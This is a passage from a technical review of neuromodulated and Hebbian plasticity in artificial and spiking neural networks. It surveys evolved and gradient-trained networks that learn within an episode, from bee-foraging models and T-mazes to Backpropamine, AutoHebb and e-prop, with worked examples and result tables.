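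In every successful run, the reward input gated the plasticity of the colour connections, so their weights changed at landing and stayed fixed during flight. The direction of the change came from the output neuron. At landing, the input for the chosen colour is −1, because that colour has just vanished from view, and the output is R − W, where R is the nectar and W is the weight for that colour. With A = −1 and the other coefficients at zero, the rule becomes

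ΔW = η(R − W)

This is a reward prediction error. The evolved rules were variations on it, and the average A in each run was between −1.0 and −1.7. But the network's layout came from an earlier hand-built model whose output neuron already computed such an error, so the designers had supplied most of the circuit that produces it. Evolution found when to learn and how to use the error.

The evolved learning rates were high, at about 0.8, which suits a world where the colours swap. They also made the bees avoid risk. If a bee expects 0.5 microlitres from a colour and finds an empty flower, its expectation drops to 0.1. It then avoids that colour and gets little chance to correct the estimate. When one colour always gave 0.5 and the other gave 1 in half its flowers, the bees preferred the constant colour, although the averages were equal. Bees that evolved without any variable flowers had the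 same preference. Niv and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, their simple learning rule produces this preference at any learning rate, and that the preference grows stronger as the rate increases.

### Evolving the neurons that emit the signal

The bees' genome could switch gates on and off but could not add neurons. Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, let mutations insert, duplicate and delete them. Each inserted neuron had an equal chance of being standard or modulatory. A modulatory neuron neither excites nor inhibits its targets. Instead, each neuron adds up its modulatory input, m, and its incoming connections from standard neurons change in proportion to

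M = tanh(m/2)

M is 0.76 when m is 2 and −0.76 when m is −2, so M can act as a gate, a gain or a signed signal. It also differs from neuron to neuron, so one part of the network can learn while another stays fixed.

The agents had to find a reward in a T-shaped maze and return home. One arm held a reward of 1 and the other 0.2, and the large reward moved after about 50 trips. In a harder version, each arm led to a second junction, so there were four ends, and the agent had to remember two turns out and two turns back. Because an agent had to search again each time the large reward moved, the best possible average total reward was 98.8 over 100 trips in the single maze and 195.2 over 200 trips in the double one.

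Soltoggio and colleagues evolved fixed networks (M = 0), plastic networks (M constant at 0.46) and networks that could use modulatory neurons, with 50 runs for each type. The plastic networks did far better than the fixed ones. Modulation brought only a small gain over plasticity alone in the single maze, but in the double maze only the modulated networks came close to the maximum. In a later repeat of the double maze, 47 of 50 runs with modulation averaged at least 180, compared with 4 of 50 with plasticity alone.

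Those four successes show that the double maze does not strictly require modulation, though modulation made good solutions much easier for the search to find. Modulation is even less necessary for simpler reward tasks. A single neuron with constant plasticity that receives reward as an ordinary input can learn which of 20 options gives the most reward and switch when the best option changes.

Soltoggio and colleagues also switched off modulation in networks that had evolved with it. The agents still followed corridors and turned at junctions, and they crashed no more often than before, but most could turn in only one direction and none could learn where the large reward was. They generally did worse than agents whose networks had evolved with plasticity alone. The modulatory neurons were therefore part of a different design rather than an addition to a working plastic network.

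In another test, evolution continued for 1,000 generations in which mutations could delete neurons but not add them. Modulatory neurons died out where they had no effect on plasticity, but an average of two per network survived where they did.

### Catastrophic forgetting

An agent in the T-maze should forget the old location when the reward moves, but many agents need to keep an old skill while they learn a new one. Artificial networks often fail at this because learning the new skill changes the weights that stored the old one. This rapid loss of old skills is called catastrophic forgetting.

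Suppose an agent eats a food if a weight w is positive. In summer it learns w = +1 for a nutritious berry. In winter a poisonous berry activates the same connection, and learning to refuse it moves w to −1. When summer returns, the agent refuses the nutritious berry. Two separate connections could store +1 and −1, provided that winter learning does not change the summer connection. A modulator signal that is zero at the summer connection during winter prevents that change.

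Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, tested whether evolution would find such an arrangement. Their agents encountered four foods in summer and four others in winter, half of them poisonous. Each season lasted five days and each life three years. The program assigned the poisonous foods at random in each life, so an agent had to learn which foods to avoid. Eating everything or nothing scored 0.5, and a perfect record scored 1.

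The networks had at most 150 connections, and evolution decided which neurons were modulatory. In half of the experiments, selection also favoured networks with fewer connections. Ellefsen and colleagues expected this to divide networks into modules, groups of neurons with many connections to each other and few to other neurons. The table gives median scores from the evolved networks.

| Condition | No connection cost | Connection cost |
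|---|---|---|
| Normal lives | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Plastic weights randomised after each season | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| No modulatory neurons | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The connection cost helped only when the agents could carry memories from one season to the next. Without the cost, erasing the weights raised the score from 0.78 to 0.91, so old learning must have interfered with new learning. With the cost, erasing them lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.91. In this task, avoiding interference therefore seems to have helped much more than remembering last year's foods, which an agent could relearn quickly.

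Networks with the connection cost were more modular, but they also had far fewer connections, with a median of 35.5 compared with 82 without the cost. Ellefsen and colleagues could not rule out that sparsity alone reduced forgetting. The most visible split between modules separated the reward and punishment inputs from the food inputs, rather than summer from winter. It appeared in 31 per cent of runs with the cost and 4 per cent without it.

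The networks in the bottom row hardly learned anything they could forget, so their results don't show that modulation prevents forgetting. Their rule had only the Hebbian product x y, with M fixed at 1. The plastic networks in the T-maze also lacked modulation, but they could evolve the other terms of the template, which may be why they did better.

### Modulators that spread through space

In *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, Velez and Clune (2017) separated the seasons directly by giving every neuron a position on a plane and putting one source of modulator at the left edge of the network and another at the right. The left source is active only in summer and the right one only in winter. After the agent eats, the source for that season emits +1 if the food was nutritious and −1 if it was poisonous.

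The signal weakens with distance from its source. Velez and Clune's equations give an M of 0.94 for a neuron at an active source emitting +1, 0.78 at a distance of 0.5, 0.23 at a distance of 1, and zero beyond 1.5. Because the sources are six units apart, no neuron receives both signals. Learning changes connections on the left in summer and on the right in winter, but never those in the middle.

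The foods were patterns of three bits, and in each season one bit determined whether a food was poisonous. Velez and Clune evolved networks with diffusion and networks with ordinary modulatory neurons, then tested the best network from each run in 80 new lives. At the end of each season, they switched learning off and tested whether the agent knew the foods of both kinds of season. An agent can know both from the second of its six seasons onwards, so it can normally pass this test at most 5 × 80 = 400 times.

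| Median result | Ordinary modulatory neurons | Diffusing modulators |
|---|---|---|
| Times the agent knew both seasons, out of 400 | 84 | 395 |
| Share of known associations kept from the previous season | 29.6% | 91.8% |
| Final score with learning switched off | 0.75 | 1 |

Even the 84 in the first column came from luck, because the same foods were poisonous in both seasons in 14 of the 80 lives. In those lives, an agent that knew one season also knew the other at the end of all six seasons (14 × 6 = 84). The final score was 0.75, which an agent earns by knowing one season perfectly and nothing about the other. A connection cost made little difference here (381 instead of 395 for the diffusion networks).

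Ordinary modulatory neurons could in theory produce the same separation, but each would need its own connection to every neuron in the right region, and those connections would have to evolve one mutation at a time. A diffusing signal reaches the whole region at once. Diffusion can also help spiking networks assign credit to particular neurons.

The experiment shows that confining plasticity can prevent forgetting, but not that evolution can find where to confine it. Velez and Clune placed the sources by hand, linked each one to a season and gave each season its own output neuron. In preliminary runs where evolution had to place and connect the sources, it often put them too close together or gave them irrelevant inputs, so learning spread to the wrong connections or occurred in the wrong season.

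### The price of the search

Evolution needs many lives to find even these small networks. Ellefsen and colleagues ran 400 networks for 20,000 generations and tested each in four lives, or 32 million lives per run. They did 100 runs for each condition. They also had to reward networks for behaving differently from the rest of the population, because otherwise the search often got stuck on poor solutions.

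The networks in Velez and Clune's experiment started with 216 connections. *Backpropamine* (Miconi, Rawal and colleagues, 2020) says that evolved networks with modulated plasticity typically have on the order of hundreds of connections. The inputs were also simple: a few colours, signals for turns in a maze, or three bits for a food. Results at this scale do not show whether evolution could organise plasticity in a network that has to learn from camera images.

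The tasks also favour plasticity by design. In each one, something important changes within a life or differs between lives, so no inherited set of responses is good enough. Niv and colleagues cite an earlier maze experiment by Unemi and others in which the ability to learn evolved only when the environment changed faster than generations turned over. If the environment stays the same for many generations, the right responses can evolve as part of the starting weights, and a network that still has to learn them loses reward through its mistakes.

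Evolution takes a lot of computation, largely because each life provides so little information. A life of 200 trips through a maze produces a single score, which doesn't show which gene to change or in which direction. Gradient descent can calculate a separate correction for every parameter if the whole learning process is differentiable.

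## Can gradient descent train a network to control its own plasticity?

A Hebbian rule consists of multiplications and additions, which have simple derivatives. Backpropagation can therefore trace an error at the end of an episode back through every weight change that contributed to it, as it does through the layers of an ordinary network. Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, used this to put gradient descent in the outer loop, where earlier researchers had mostly used evolution. Their networks learned within each episode but had no modulator signal. The networks in *Backpropamine*, a follow-up from the same group, also compute their own modulator signal, M.

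### A fixed part and a plastic part

In differentiable plasticity, each connection has a fixed weight w and a plastic part P. Its total weight is

w + αP

Here α is a plasticity coefficient, not the learning rate of the earlier formulas. A connection with α = 0 is an ordinary fixed one, and a connection with w = 0 depends entirely on what has happened in the episode. P starts at zero in every episode and then follows a Hebbian rule:

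P ← (1 − η)P + ηxy

where x is the sender's activity one step earlier and y is the receiver's activity now. The rate η sets how quickly new joint activity enters P and how quickly old activity fades from it. After the episode, gradient descent adjusts w, α and η, and the next episode begins with P back at zero. The trained numbers thus correspond to an evolved genome, and P to what an animal learns in its lifetime.

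If a connection has w = 0.2, α = 0.5 and η = 0.1, and x = 1 and y = 0.8 at the first step, P rises to 0.08 and the total weight to 0.24. With the two activities held constant, a small increase in w raises the total weight by the same amount. The same increase in α has 0.08 times that effect, and in η it has 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times that effect. If a stronger connection would have reduced the final error, backpropagation uses these derivatives to work out how to change each of the three numbers. In a full network the activities also depend on earlier weights, and standard software includes this dependence when it calculates the derivatives.

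### Memory for patterns and places

Hand-designed Hebbian networks can store patterns and complete them from fragments, so Miconi and colleagues first tested whether gradient descent could produce such a network. In each episode, a recurrent network of 1,001 neurons received five new random patterns of 1,000 bits, three times each. It then received one of the patterns with half the bits missing and had to fill them in. After about 200 training episodes, it got fewer than 1 per cent of the bits wrong.

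Miconi and colleagues could not get any network with fixed weights to do this. They tried a simple recurrent network and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose units have gates that control what they store and forget. Both have to keep the patterns in their ongoing activity. On a smaller task with two patterns of 50 bits, an LSTM with 2,050 neurons learned imperfectly after about 500,000 episodes, while a plastic network with 51 neurons took 2,000 episodes.

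Another test used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. A network saw one example each of five unfamiliar characters and then had to classify a new drawing of one of them. The network had more than 111,000 parameters but only 320 plastic connections, and it was right 98.3 per cent of the time. The best competing method reached 99.1 per cent.

The researchers also built a maze of 9 × 9 squares with an invisible reward on one of them. An agent that found the reward restarted from a random square and had to find its way back. The reward stayed in place for each 250-step episode and moved before the next. Plastic networks collected clearly more reward than networks with fixed weights, which settled on a poor strategy. Networks in which all connections shared one α also settled at a low level of reward, so good performance required gradient descent to set the amount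 of plasticity separately for each connection.

The maze comparison is somewhat biased towards plastic networks, because a recurrent layer with an α for every connection has twice as many trainable parameters as one without. Reward entered the network as an ordinary input, one step after the agent earned it, and had no special effect on the weight changes.

### Two rules for a self-generated signal

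Miconi and colleagues then replaced the constant rate η with a signal that changes from moment to moment. In their simple rule,

P ← clip(P + Mxy)

where clip keeps P between −1 and 1. M is an extra output of the network, so it can depend on anything that affects the network's activity, including reward. In the reward tasks it lies between −1 and 1.

The simple rule applies M to the activity of the present moment. For a signal that arrives late, Miconi and colleagues added an eligibility trace, e, which gives the retroactive rule:

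P ← clip(P + Me)

e ← (1 − η)e + ηxy

Suppose both neurons have an activity of 1 at one step and η = 0.1. This leaves a trace of 0.1. If the neurons are not active together again, the trace shrinks by a tenth at each step and reaches 0.059 after five steps. If M is then 0.8, P rises by 0.8 × 0.059 = 0.047. With α = 0.5, the total weight rises by about 0.024. Under the simple rule, the same late signal would not have changed this connection, because its neurons were no longer active together.

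Gradient descent also has to train the connections that produce M. In the example, a small increase in M would have raised P by 0.059 times that amount. The same M reaches every plastic connection, so backpropagation adds up the effects on all of them. If the combined changes would have reduced the later error, gradient descent adjusts the network to produce a higher M in similar situations.

In the reward tasks, the outer loop also uses an error signal much like dopamine's. Miconi and colleagues trained their agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm that relies on a critic's prediction error, because actions are sampled at random and the maze is not differentiable. M itself can take whatever form helps the agent collect reward within an episode, and need not be a prediction error.

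### Cues, mazes and words

The first *Backpropamine* task required an agent to find out which of four cues was the target. Each cue was a random string of 20 bits, new in every episode. On each trial the agent saw two cues in succession and then had to say whether either was the target. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each 200-step episode contained about 15 trials.

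In ten runs of each network type, both modulated versions learned the task, while plastic networks without modulation and networks with fixed weights failed. Comparing modulated with unmodulated plasticity here is fairer than the comparison with fixed weights in the maze, because M adds only one output to a network of 200 recurrent neurons.

Modulation had a smaller advantage in an easier version of the task, where the four cues were the same short codes in every episode, so the agent only had to learn which one was the target. Unmodulated plastic networks could learn this too, though somewhat more slowly than modulated ones. Modulation therefore seems to help most when an agent has to memorise something complicated and its link to reward at the same time.

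In successful networks, M responded to reward, but differently from run to run. In one run it tended to be negative after a correct answer and positive after a mistake, and in another the reverse. The sign of M means little by itself, because a connection with a negative α becomes stronger when P falls. M was often negative on the step just after the network received its reward. In two runs with the retroactive rule, M instead became strongly positive after the reward and then strongly negative. Miconi and colleagues did not work out how these patterns produce learning.

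They repeated the maze task with 100 neurons and episodes of 200 steps. Modulated networks again collected more reward than unmodulated plastic ones, over nine runs each.

The third task had no reward. LSTMs predicted the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with 929,000 words for training. The score was perplexity, where 100 means that the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. Each LSTM layer in the modulated versions computed its own M from its previous activity.

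| Network | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small LSTM with fixed weights | 104.26 |
| Small LSTM with unmodulated plasticity | 103.80 |
| Small LSTM with simple modulation | 102.65 |
| Small LSTM with retroactive modulation | 102.48 |
| Large LSTM with fixed weights | 62.48 |
| Large LSTM with simple modulation | 61.44 |

The table gives the mean of 16 runs for the small networks, which had 4.8 million parameters each, and the median of five runs for the large ones, which had 24.2 million. Miconi and colleagues made the plastic LSTMs slightly narrower so that they would not have more parameters than the others.

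The gains from modulation are statistically reliable but very small. Retroactive modulation cut perplexity by 1.7 per cent in both the small and large networks. For the small network, this means the typical probability it gave to the correct word rose from 0.96 to 0.98 per cent. For comparison, without any plasticity, the large LSTM's perplexity was 42 points lower than the small one's. The difference between the simple and retroactive rules could be due to chance.

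The two LSTM designs date from 2014 and 2017, and language modelling has since moved to transformers, so the result is weak evidence of what modulated plasticity would do in a current system. The result did show that gradient descent could train modulated plasticity in a network with millions of parameters, far more than the evolved networks had.

### Carrying the method to spikes

In *SpikePropamine*, Schmidgall, Ashkanazy and colleagues (2021) applied the same two-part weight to spiking networks, using surrogate gradients to backpropagate through the spikes. They averaged spikes over short intervals to get firing rates and used these in versions of Oja's rule and the BCM rule, each with and without modulation. Each neuron receives its own modulator signal M, a weighted sum of the firing rates in its layer with trained weights, rather than a single number broadcast to all neurons.

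The first task imitates a rodent experiment in a T-shaped maze. Seven cues appear one after another, each on the left or the right. After a delay, the agent has to turn towards the side that had more cues. Forty input neurons carry the left cues, the right cues, a signal marking the moment of decision, and noise. They feed 64 hidden neurons, with no feedback connections.

A network of this kind with fixed weights could not solve the task, but all the plastic ones could. Those with modulation finished training about 50 iterations sooner. Noisier spikes hardly slowed learning. Without modulation, Oja's rule made the hidden neurons fire almost twice as often as in the other plastic networks. Modulation removed this side effect, and fewer spikes mean lower energy use on a neuromorphic chip.

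In the second task, Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot has to run forward in a vertical plane by moving six joints. Modulation gave no advantage in training. This is unsurprising because the right movement depends mostly on the current position of the joints, so the agent has little to learn or remember within an episode.

When Schmidgall and colleagues then changed the friction in the trained robots' joints or added noise to their movements, the plastic networks lost less performance than the network with fixed weights. The plastic networks did no better with noisy observations. Plasticity therefore helped in some unfamiliar conditions, but there is no sign that modulation was responsible.

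The T-maze result also needs qualifying, because the same input neurons signalled left and right throughout training. The network therefore had no new association to learn in an episode. It only had to count cues and remember the result until the decision, using its plastic weights as working memory. Recurrent spiking networks with fixed weights can also solve this task, because circulating activity can preserve the count.

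In *Meta-SpikePropamine*, Schmidgall and Hays (2023) changed the task to require learning. Before each episode, the program shuffles the 20 input neurons, so a neuron that signalled a left cue in the last episode may now signal a right cue or carry only noise. The network goes through the maze once with mostly left cues and once with mostly right cues, then takes a test run.

The modulator signals come from a second spiking network with fixed weights. It receives the same inputs, the activity of the first network's hidden neurons and, during the two practice runs, feedback from the environment. STDP leaves separate traces for strengthening and weakening, as in Gurney and colleagues' model, and each has its own modulator signal:

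Δw = M₊e₊ + M₋e₋

Gradient descent trains both the plasticity rule and the network that controls it. Thirty networks, each trained separately with five cues per run, averaged 95.6 per cent accuracy on new shuffles. Accuracy was 98.1 per cent with one cue but fell to 68.7 per cent with 15, so the learned rule carried over only partly to longer sequences.

The feedback in this task was two numbers that indicated which side was correct, whereas a reward would have indicated only whether the agent's own choice was right. The experiment therefore shows learning from one labelled example of each kind rather than from trial and error.

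A second task used the Omniglot characters. The network saw one character for 20 milliseconds and then five others in succession, and had to pick the one of the same kind. The modulating network was active only during the first character and received no feedback. The plastic network was wrong 20.4 per cent of the time, while the same architecture with fixed weights was wrong about 80 per cent of the time, which is chance. Four people who tried the task informally were wrong about 15 per cent of the time.

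### Adapting without any weight change

An agent can also learn within an episode while all its weights stay fixed. The running average of reward shows how. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent updates its estimate by

V ← 0.9V + 0.1r

A single linear neuron can hold the estimate V in its activity if it has a connection to itself with a weight of 0.9 and an input from the reward with a weight of 0.1. The activity changes with every reward, while both weights stay fixed. A larger recurrent network can keep several such quantities and use gates to change how quickly each one updates.

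*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) proposes that dopamine carries a reward prediction error that slowly adjusts the weights of a recurrent network made up of the prefrontal cortex and the regions connected to it. Under this theory, if the animal meets many related tasks, those weights come to produce a second learning algorithm, which runs entirely in the network's activity.

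To test the idea, they trained an LSTM by reinforcement learning on a series of two-option bandit tasks, each with its own reward probabilities. The network's inputs included its last action and the last reward. They then froze the weights and gave the network new tasks. It tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard bandit algorithms. After training on tasks in which the two probabilities always added up to 1, it found the better option faster, because a poor result from one option suggested that the other was better.

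Another simulation reproduced an experiment in which people learned faster when the odds were changing than when they were stable. After training on episodes of varying volatility, the network did the same with its weights frozen. Its effective learning rate was thousands of times higher than the 0.00005 used to train it, and 37 per cent of its units tracked how changeable the odds were.

This suggests that dopamine could carry an error-like signal even though the learning rate varies, because prefrontal activity could adjust the rate. That would fit Mah and colleagues' recordings in expert rats. The simulations make the theory plausible, but they do not show that prefrontal activity, rather than fast synaptic change, adjusts the learning rate in animals.

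### What plastic weights add

Plastic weights offer more storage than activity does, since a fully connected network of 200 neurons has 200 activities and 40,000 connections. Storing information in the connections also leaves the neurons free for other computation, and the information can persist while they are inactive. A two-option bandit requires tracking only a few quantities, so plasticity can add little. Five patterns of 1,000 bits are much harder to store in activity alone, which is consistent with the large advantage of plastic networks in that test.

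In *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, Miconi and Kay (2023) designed a task that reset all of the network's activity and eligibility traces after every trial, so that only the plastic weights could carry information to the next. Each episode had a new set of four to nine random stimuli in a hidden order. On each trial, the network saw two of them, chose which was higher in the order and received feedback on whether its choice was correct. The first 20 trials used only adjacent stimuli, and the last ten could use any pair.

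A network with the retroactive rule and 200 recurrent neurons learned such lists and answered correctly for pairs it had never seen together. It was more accurate for stimuli far apart in the order than for neighbours, even though it had practised only on neighbours. Monkeys and people show the same pattern. The trained network in effect gives each stimulus a rank and compares two stimuli by subtracting one rank from the other. If A, B, C and D have ranks of 3, 2, 1 and 0, B and C differ by 1 but B and D differ by 2, so a small error in a rank is less likely to reverse the answer for B and D.

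The network could also join two lists, although its training had not included this. Once it had learned A to D and E to H separately, it could order the whole series after four trials with D and E. Miconi and Kay traced this to a form of recall. When D and E appear, the network reactivates stimuli previously paired with them, such as C and F. M then changes the ranks of the recalled stimuli along with those of D and E. In some training runs, the network learned a less efficient method without this recall and could not join lists.

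The trained value of η was close to 1 in many experiments, so the eligibility trace lasted only about one step. That was enough because each trial had four steps. The stimuli came at step 1, the choice at step 2 and the feedback at step 3, when M could still act on the link between the activity of the first two steps. The task therefore doesn't test whether gradient descent can find traces that last through long delays.

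Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, simplified the design further. Their main network has no recurrent connections, and a separate control network produces M from two inputs: the main network's last hidden layer and a feedback signal that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Between trials, the plastic part changes by

P ← λP + ηMxy

where λ sets how much of the old value remains. Gradient descent trains everything except P.

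They tested four abilities. Ranking is Miconi and Kay's task with eight items. In grouping, the network learns from some pairs which items belong together and has to infer the rest. In the linking tests, the network has to join two rankings or add a new item to a group without further outer-loop training. The table shows the share of correct answers on pairs the network had to infer, averaged over six trained networks. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

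| Network | Ranking | Grouping | Joining two rankings | Adding to a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian, xy term only, no M | 76.5% | 71.7% | 78.7% | 62.1% |
| Hebbian, four-term rule, no M | 87.8% | 84.4% | 83.8% | 68.4% |
| AutoHebb with one M | 90.4% | 94.5% | 91.8% | 89.2% |
| AutoHebb with two signals | 98.6% | 93.3% | 97.6% | 87.2% |

The four-term rule is the template with coefficients A to D that evolutionary studies often use. Compared with this rule, a single modulator signal, M, made little difference on the ranking task, where the margins of error overlap, but a large difference on the task of adding to a group. A second modulator signal helped most on the tasks of ranking and joining rankings.

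Having a second signal helped even more when the network had to learn a ranking and then a grouping in the same episode, with no cue that the task had changed. Afterwards, AutoHebb with two signals was right on 87.7 per cent of the ranking pairs and 77.2 per cent of the grouping pairs. The one-signal version scored 70.0 and 56.7 per cent, no clear improvement on the unmodulated four-term rule (71.6 and 51.9 per cent). However, only three runs of the one-signal version were available, and they varied widely.

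In many learning models, showing the same pair repeatedly can disrupt a ranking because the weights keep changing long after the network has learned the pair. In AutoHebb, M shrank as the repetitions continued, limiting further weight changes, and later answers stayed accurate even though the network's training had not included such repetitions. AutoHebb also handled lists of 20 items after training on lists of eight.

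Levine and colleagues removed parts from the network until it stopped working. They found that ranking needs only one layer of plastic weights, which store a rank for each item, while joining rankings needs two layers. The first layer links each item to its former partners, and the second stores the outcomes of past trials. Given a pair, the network retrieves the items' partners and includes the partners' outcomes in its estimate of each item's rank. Miconi and Kay's network also retrieves partners, but does so to change their stored ranks.

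These studies provide good evidence that modulation improves Hebbian learning when an agent has to infer relations between new items. They provide less evidence about how plasticity compares with recurrent activity as a form of memory. Miconi and Kay deliberately prevented their network from holding memories in its activity, and Levine and colleagues compared AutoHebb with other meta-learning and continual-learning methods but not with a recurrent network like that of Wang and colleagues. The most direct comparisons are still those of 2018 and 2019, in which networks with fixed weights failed to memorise long, arbitrary patterns.

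An agent can use both. The *Backpropamine* networks are recurrent, so they can store information in activity as well as in P. Miconi and colleagues also suggest using gradient descent to train a plasticity rule that then shapes a network of the kind Wang and colleagues describe. They add that such rules would first have to deal with the unsupervised bias, which gradient descent doesn't automatically remove.

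### The cost of backpropagating through a lifetime

To train a plastic network, the computer has to record how every plastic weight changed during the episode. In the cue task, with 200 neurons and 200 steps, a record of the activities has 40,000 numbers, but a record of P has 8 million. Schmidgall and Hays name this memory requirement as one of the main limits of their method. It makes networks hard to train over long lifetimes, where learning from experience should be most useful.

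Only the outer loop requires backpropagation. After training, the network learns by its own local rule, so Schmidgall and Hays suggest training the rule on conventional computers and then running it on a neuromorphic chip.

Progress with spiking networks has been slow. Confavreux, Agnes and colleagues (2025) note in *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules in recurrent spiking networks* that researchers had optimised plasticity rules only in two-layer feedforward spiking networks on simple tasks. One reason is that realistic rules for spikes have many parameters.

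Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, avoid training over whole lifetimes by giving up the Hebbian inner loop. Their main network learns by ordinary backpropagation throughout its life. A second network keeps a slow running average of the main network's weights, and a controller mixes the two for each neuron, depending on the current input and the neurons' recent activity:

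total weight = aθ + bφ

Here θ is the current weight, φ is its slow average, and the controller sets a and b. With θ = 0.6 and φ = 0.2, the total is 0.5 if a = 0.5 and b = 1, and 0.2 if a = 0 and b = 1. The controller also adjusts the shape of each neuron's response and adds an offset to the neuron's output.

NeuMoSync was tested on long series of image-classification tasks, in which ordinary networks gradually lose their ability to learn. It kept this ability and did especially well when it had to memorise new random labels for each task. But its modulation changes how the neurons respond rather than how a Hebbian rule changes their weights, and backpropagation still calculates a separate correction for every weight whenever the network learns.

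## How close can a broadcast signal come to backpropagation?

Backpropagation gives each connection its own correction, while a broadcast modulator signal, M, gives all of them the same number. One number was enough for the TD-STDP agents that balanced a pole, but they had only one layer of weights to learn. The larger the network, the more each update based on a single number depends on chance.

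### Why the noise grows with the network

Suppose an agent adds a small random change ξᵢ to each of its n weights and observes how the reward changes. Each ξᵢ has a mean of zero and a variance of σ². If the reward rises by gᵢ for each unit of increase in weight i, the total change in reward is

ΔR = g₁ξ₁ + g₂ξ₂ + … + gₙξₙ

The agent then changes each weight in proportion to ΔR × ξᵢ, much as Schweighofer and Doya's algorithm does for metaparameters. For the first weight, this product is

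ΔR × ξ₁ = g₁ξ₁² + ξ₁(g₂ξ₂ + … + gₙξₙ)

The first term averages g₁σ², which moves the weight in the right direction. The remaining terms come from the perturbations of all the other weights. Their sum averages zero over many trials, but on any one trial it is usually much larger than the first term. If g has the same size for all n weights, the sum is typically √(n − 1) times as large as the first term, which is 10 times for 101 weights and 100 times for 10,001.

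Averaging over K trials divides the noise by √K, so the agent needs about n − 1 trials to reduce the noise to the size of the useful term. Backpropagation finds all n values of g in one backward pass.

Perturbing neurons instead of weights reduces the problem. A layer of 100 neurons with 100 inputs each has 10,000 weights, but perturbing each neuron's total input takes only 100 random numbers. Each weight's effect can then be calculated by multiplying the effect of that total input by the sending neuron's activity, which is available at the synapse. The noise falls from about 100 times the useful term to about ten times, but it still grows with the number of neurons.

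### Measuring what the noise did

García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025), in *Noise-based reward-modulated learning*, keep the random search but get more information from each trial. At every step, their network calculates its action probabilities twice, once with noise in its neurons and once without. It then compares the two probabilities of the action it took:

ρ = log p(with noise) − log p(without noise)

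Each synapse adds up a trace, and the reward r, measured against its running average r̄, turns the trace into a weight change:

e = Σ ρ ξ̄ x

Δw = η(r − r̄)e

Here x is the sender's activity, and ξ̄ is the receiver's noise divided by the squared size of all the noise in its layer. The sum covers every step since the last reward and does not decay.

For example, suppose the noise raises the probability of pushing left from 0.50 to 0.55, and the agent pushes left. Then ρ is 0.095, and a better-than-usual reward shifts the weights in the direction of the noise. If the noise had lowered the probability to 0.45, ρ would have been −0.105, and the same reward would have shifted the weights in the direction opposite to the noise.

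An older rule, reward-modulated Hebbian learning, leaves out ρ. Its only evidence of whether the noise helped is the reward, which also depends on which action the agent happened to draw. ρ measures how the noise affected the network's choice, so the reward is needed only to judge whether that choice was good. But ρ is also a single number for the whole network, combining the effects of every neuron's noise, so the updates still become noisier as the network grows.

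García Fernández and colleagues compared their rule with the older one and with a version that calculates exact gradients by backpropagation. In one task, the agent moved around a ring to reach a target and received a reward at every step. The other two tasks, CartPole and Acrobot, gave a single reward at the end of a sequence of actions. Over five runs each, the new rule matched backpropagation on all three tasks, and the older rule did not.

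The result also held on CartPole and Acrobot in networks with two and three hidden layers, where the older rule barely improved. Both the new rule and backpropagation needed more trials as the network got deeper, but the increase was smaller for backpropagation. The backpropagation agent used the same running average of reward instead of a critic. The comparison therefore isolates the quality of the gradient estimate but does not include the strongest gradient-based agents.

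The extra information requires a second pass through the network at every step. Analog circuits cannot switch off their noise for this pass, but they can average several noisy passes. On Acrobot, two noisy passes were enough for learning, and ten made early learning slightly faster.

### A separate learning signal for each neuron

Another way to reduce the noise is to tell each neuron more about the error. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, do this with a method called e-prop, short for eligibility propagation, which *Biologically inspired alternatives to backpropagation through time* (2019) had introduced a year earlier. It splits the gradient for each weight into two factors:

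dE/dw = Σ L(t) × e(t)

E is the loss, a measure of how far the network's output is from its target, and the sum runs over all time steps. The learning signal L(t) is how much a spike from the receiving neuron at time t changes E. The trace e(t) is how much the weight affects that spike, counting only events inside the receiving neuron. At each step the weight changes by −ηL(t)e(t). This is a three-factor rule in which each neuron receives its own modulator signal.

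In a simple spiking neuron, the trace is

e = ψ x̄

where x̄ is a fading count of recent input spikes and ψ is the surrogate gradient, which is largest when the neuron's voltage is near its threshold. This trace is short. With a typical time constant of 20 milliseconds, practically nothing remains after a second.

Bellec and colleagues therefore included adaptive neurons, whose firing threshold rises after each spike and slowly returns to normal. An input can affect such a neuron's firing long after the voltage has settled, so its trace has a second, slower part. If the threshold recovers with a time constant of two seconds, 61 per cent of the slow part remains after one second. The designer does not have to choose the length of the trace separately, because it follows from how long past activity affects the neuron.

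The split is exact if L includes all the effects of a spike. But a spike can also make other neurons fire, and those neurons may affect the output later. The network cannot know these effects at time t, and calculating them afterwards would require backpropagation through time. E-prop uses only the present output errors:

L = Σ Bₖ(yₖ − yₖ*)

Here yₖ is the activity of output k, yₖ* is its target, and Bₖ is the weight of a feedback connection from that output to the neuron.

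Suppose the correct answer is left, so the targets are 1 for left and 0 for right, and the network outputs 0.7 and 0.3. The errors are −0.3 and +0.3. A neuron with feedback weights of 0.5 from left and −0.2 from right gets L = −0.21, so its recently active synapses grow. A neuron with weights of −0.1 and 0.4 gets L = +0.15, so its recently active synapses shrink. With a single broadcast error, both neurons would have received the same signal.

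Backpropagation would set the feedback weights equal to the network's output weights. Bellec and colleagues tested equal weights, fixed random weights, and random weights that change by a local rule. All three worked on their cue-counting task, so the feedback weights do not need to match the output weights exactly.

### What the approximation leaves out

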